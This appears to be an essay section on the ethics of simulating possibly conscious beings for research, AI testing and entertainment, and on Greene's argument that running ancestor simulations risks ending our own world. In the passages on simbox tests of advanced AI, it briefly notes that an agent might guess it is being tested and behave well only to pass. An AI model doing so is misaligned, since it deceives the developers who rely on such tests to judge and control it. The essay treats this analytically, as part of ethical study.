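Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a suitably organised computer could have it. Biological theorists think it depends on something in living tissue. Chalmers defends functionalism with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons, one at a time, with electronic parts that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour doesn't change, and she still says she enjoys the taste of coffee. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have taken her from full consciousness to none. If it faded gradually, at some stage she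 would sincerely report a rich taste while experiencing almost nothing. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that she stays conscious throughout.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone could replace a person's neurons without changing her behaviour. He suspects that experience depends on electrical oscillations in neurons, produced as ions cross cell membranes. A computer could represent these oscillations without having them, just as a weather model can represent rain without producing any. Chalmers (2024) replies in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that the parts of a computer really affect one another in oscillating patterns, so a simulation can have the same structure as the brain's activity. The simulation doesn't need perfect timing either, because neurons are too noisy to rely on it.

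Godfrey-Smith answered Chalmers point by point in *Simulation Scenarios* (2025). Chalmers hopes that replacing actual neurons will provide evidence in the coming decades, but that might not persuade everyone. If the patient still says she is conscious, a biological theorist can reply that the new parts were designed to make her say so. Chalmers accepts that biological views are serious possibilities, so people who run simulations can't safely assume that either side is right.

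Even if functionalism is true, the replacement argument, which concerns close copies of brains, is little help in judging whether a language model that plays a shopkeeper is conscious. The model works very differently from a shopkeeper's brain. Saad wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether any existing computer technology was the right sort to produce consciousness.

He also estimated how likely people are to run conscious simulations. If they become feasible, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that people will run them on a large scale intentionally, a 40 per cent chance that people will do so unwittingly, and a 25 per cent chance that nobody will run them on a large scale. These add up to more than 100 because people might do both. Combining them with his 60 per cent chance that such simulations become feasible within a century gives:

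| Outcome, if technological progress continues | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large conscious simulations don't become feasible | 40 per cent |
| They become feasible, but nobody runs them on a large scale | 15 per cent |
| People run them, always intentionally | 21 per cent |
| People run them, always unwittingly | 9 per cent |
| People run some intentionally and others unwittingly | 15 per cent |

These are one philosopher's rough guesses, and the table makes them look more precise than they are. Still, they imply about a one in four chance that people will create large numbers of conscious beings without believing they have. Saad gives only about a 5 per cent chance that a universally enforced ban would prevent large-scale use.

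### What would harm the inhabitants

Suffering is the clearest harm. Dozens of simulated soldiers die in a typical round of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. They are presumably unconscious, but players might not notice if the soldiers in a later game were conscious. Simulated workers might be most productive in a state of anxious, extreme focus, which would give their owners a reason to keep them that way. Saad also worries about people who want to cause suffering. They could hide a simulation on a computer that outsiders can't inspect, and digital minds might be capable of worse suffering than biological ones.

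Deceiving simulated people about their world may harm them less than it seems. Chalmers argues that people in a good enough simulation would be right about most things. A villager who believes there is a river south of her village is correct, even though the river is made of computation. He thinks her life could be roughly as good as one outside a simulation. It would be worse for her to be wrong about something she cares about, such as if her husband of thirty years were one of Bostrom's shadow-people and had never felt anything for her.

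Switching off a simulated person without pain would still deprive her of the rest of her life. Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes running many simbox worlds in parallel, "pruning" the less useful ones and merging those that have grown alike. Pruning an inhabited world would kill everyone in it unless the developers kept copies. If the developers merged two worlds and a woman had a child in only one of them, they would have to decide which life she had lived.

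### Why better tests can be worse for the inhabitants

A simulation can reveal more if its inhabitants are more lifelike, but they may also have stronger moral claims. Greene argues that to behave like real people, simulated people would need to carry out nearly the same computations as a human mind. If computation is enough for consciousness, they would probably be conscious.

But similar behaviour doesn't always require similar computation. In Park and colleagues' study, a language model predicted many of a person's survey answers from a two-hour interview. Like a pollster, it could do this without having that person's feelings. Researchers can probably avoid the conflict when they only need accurate answers to familiar questions.

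Researchers who simulate a nuclear crisis need the simulated leaders to reach decisions the way real leaders do, and real leaders in a nuclear crisis are frightened. A simulation that reproduced the effects of fear in enough detail to be trustworthy might also make the simulated leaders feel afraid, and researchers may not be able to avoid this.

The conflict is hardest to avoid in tests of advanced AI. For Ansa's choice in Cannell's final test to mean anything, the developers must create someone with a strong interest in staying alive and then invite her to give up her life. They also can't ask for her consent without revealing the test. Bradley and Saad argue more generally in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them.

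### How well each use could justify the harm

Research could bring great benefits, but it might require enormous harm. In the earlier example of simulated centuries, 10,000 runs contained 392 nuclear wars. If each war killed five billion people, as in Xia and colleagues' estimate, about two trillion simulated people would die, roughly twenty times the number of people who have ever lived by Bostrom's count. A million runs would cause nearly 200 trillion more deaths. The resulting estimate of the risk of nuclear war would be more precise, but it would still be wrong because the simulated leaders were too calm.

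Smaller studies could also be cruel. Greene mentions work that uses simulations to evaluate criminal sentencing, and asks readers to imagine an advanced version with simulated jails. To compare ten-year and twenty-year sentences, researchers would have to make conscious simulated people serve them.

Entertainment is the weakest justification for simulating conscious people, because its benefits are smaller and a convincing imitation would usually be enough. Running even a pleasant simulation might wrong its inhabitants. The guests at Hanson's simulated party might enjoy their eight hours, but if they are conscious, the host has given them false childhood memories and plans they won't live to carry out. Wanting conscious victims because imitations are less fun makes the act worse.

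The case for running simulated worlds is strongest when they are used to test advanced AI, since the tests might prevent a disaster for everyone. These tests may also need far fewer inhabitants. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents if the agents share most of their memories and skills. He thinks the danger of losing control to a selfish AI outweighs duties to simulated agents for now. He says it will be "a good day" when the two concerns weigh equally, because most of the danger will then have passed.

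But the size of the danger justifies only harm that helps reduce it. If an agent guesses that it is in a test and behaves well to pass, the developers learn very little from its suffering. Large-scale testing could also involve many more minds than Cannell's villages. In one of Saad's imagined futures, the AI agents held in safety facilities outnumber humans.

### Remedies and their limits

Chalmers would slow down a simulation of conscious AIs rather than switch it off. The inhabitants wouldn't notice, and they would keep their futures as long as the computer kept running. But at a thousandth of normal speed, someone with forty years left to live would need the computer to run for another 40,000 years, which no company can promise. Slowing the simulation also doesn't reduce an inhabitant's pain, since the same amount is just spread over a longer period in the outside world.

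Cannell proposes archiving every agent of moral worth so that someone could revive it later. He estimates that storing one mind, roughly 10 terabytes, cost about $100 a year in 2022. He expects that running a mind will eventually take about 10 watts, as a brain does, and cost about $10 a year. Supporting 100 billion minds would then cost $1 trillion a year, which he thinks the present world economy could afford. Running a mind looks cheaper than storing it only because the running figure is a forecast and the storage figure is a 2022 price. On 2022 chips, running a mind cost far more than storing it.

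This could work for a few villages, but not for 10,000 simulated centuries with eight billion people alive at the end of each. Storing those 80 trillion minds at $100 each per year would cost $8 quadrillion a year, dozens of times the size of the world economy, though compression might reduce this greatly. A harder problem is that an archived mind gains nothing unless somebody revives it. Cannell writes that nobody, on balance, wants to give resources to completely unaligned beings, so the agents that failed the test might stay in storage forever.

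Developers could instead fill their worlds with inhabitants who feel nothing. Cannell's simboxes would already use simple characters, controlled by the program that runs the world, alongside the agents under test. But there is no "consciousness meter", as Chalmers puts it, and developers couldn't rely on the characters' own statements, since a program can deny having feelings whether or not it has any. Saad suggests testing digital minds for consciousness, which may be easier than testing animals because researchers can inspect, copy and alter digital minds. To run the tests, however, researchers would have to create minds that might be conscious. Developers also couldn't replace the agent under test with an unfeeling one if the abilities that make it worth testing also make it conscious.

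Developers could allow conscious inhabitants but limit their pain to spare them the worst suffering. Cannell suggests that developers could avoid pain or fake it to some extent. He accepts that any agent with preferences will find some situations worse than others, but he thinks human and animal pain goes beyond what an agent needs in order to learn. He cites suicide as evidence, because an agent that only wanted to keep its options open would never choose it.

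A limit on physical pain would still leave grief and loneliness, and a test like Ansa's depends on her having people to lose. The limit might also make the results misleading. An agent that has never been badly hurt might be kind in a world where nobody else can be, yet fail to understand what it was doing to people outside. Programmers could also get the limit wrong. Saad cites an accident at OpenAI in which a reversed sign caused a version of GPT-2 to be trained to express negative sentiment while the researchers slept. A similar mistake in the code that controls pain could make the inhabitants suffer more instead of less.

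### Replacing harmful experiments

Simulations could also prevent suffering by replacing experiments on people and animals. Saad notes that medical researchers have often harmed or killed people who had not consented. A simulated patient might let researchers discover that a drug is dangerous without giving it to anyone. He cites a case where computer models based on human biology predicted drug damage to the heart better than animal experiments did. In 2022 the United States dropped its federal requirement to test experimental drugs on animals before human trials.

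He also considers challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. These trials have helped develop vaccines or treatments for smallpox, influenza and malaria, but ethical objections sometimes prevent them. Using unconscious simulated subjects would avoid these objections and could save time in an epidemic. But the simulation would have to predict how the human body responds to the infection, which researchers may not know when a disease is new.

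The best opportunities are probably in studies of organs and cells, because researchers can simulate a heart without simulating a mind. In research on mental suffering, the benefits must again be weighed against the harm to simulated people. Saad imagines simulations leading to a psychological treatment that reduces future suffering by 1 per cent, which would be an immense benefit if trillions of people live in the future. But if researchers tested a treatment for despair on simulated patients, the patients might have to feel despair for the test to be informative.

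### Whether running simulations could end our own world

Greene's argument, first published online in 2018, concerns a danger to the simulators themselves. It applies to ancestor simulations, whose inhabitants could eventually build their own.

1. If our civilisation is going to run many ancestor simulations, we are probably in one already.
2. Our simulators' computer has limited capacity, and simulations within simulations could demand more and more of it without end.
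3. The simulators might respond by ending our world. They could change it instead, for example by making our computers fail, but then it would no longer show them how history would have gone.
4. It is irrational to run an experiment unless the chance that it destroys us is exceedingly small.

Greene concludes that we should not run ancestor simulations. He gives the example of a scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that simulates millions of versions of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Suppose the results are worth 1 to her, being ended is worth −1, and not running the program is worth 0. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the real one, so if one Margaret decides to run the program, the others probably do too. A Margaret who decides to run it is therefore almost certainly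 simulated, and the expected value of her decision is close to −1.

This calculation treats her decision as evidence about which Margaret she is. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, gives no clear answer, because running the program looks more dangerous the surer she is that she will run it. Greene regards running it as irrational either way.

For a whole civilisation, the possible loss is much larger than the gain. If the end of our world is 1,000 times as bad as the simulations are good, running them makes sense only if the chance that they end it is below about 0.1 per cent. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom puts the chance that we are simulated at about 20 per cent and Chalmers at about 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, running the simulations makes sense only if the chance that any simulators would end our world in response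 is below 0.5 per cent. The chance that we are simulated should rise if we are about to start our own ancestor simulations, because that would show that civilisations like ours can survive long enough to run them and choose to do so.

Greene considers several objections. One is that the simulators might allow some nesting. He replies that the risk would remain substantial unless they allowed a great deal, and nobody inside could know how much more was allowed. Another is that they might move us to a paradise when our simulation ends, which he compares to speculative theology. A third is that every new technology and every extra person uses more computing power, so by the same logic we should stop having children. Greene answers that these demands are limited and roughly predictable, whereas nested simulations can multiply without end. He also denies that his argument repeats Pascal's wager,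 the case for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, since his argument relies only on finite losses and on a possibility for which he thinks there is evidence.

The third premise is the weakest. Simulators could limit our world's computing power and let it run more slowly, as Chalmers would do with simulated AIs. We wouldn't notice, though the simulators might lose patience if they were waiting for results. They might also want to see what happens when a civilisation starts running simulations, especially if they suspect that they are simulated themselves. They might end worlds that never try, in which case avoiding simulations would also be risky. Their curiosity would give them a reason to keep our world running, but it would not reduce the computing power they need.

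Greene makes a similar argument against experiments to find out whether we are simulated. In 2012 physicists proposed looking for signs of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares such a test to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. Finding nothing would reveal little, he argues, and a positive result might spoil the simulators' research and lead them to end the simulation. But a positive result might not change history much, because people would still have jobs, elections and wars to worry about, and many already believe that someone created the world.

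Neither argument is a reason to stop running today's simulations, which contain nothing like a civilisation able to simulate its own past. Cannell's villagers couldn't simulate theirs either, because they have no computers. The danger would be hard to remove by programming ancestor simulations to stop before their inhabitants can build their own. Greene points out that if we did this, we would have more reason to suspect that someone had programmed our world in the same way.
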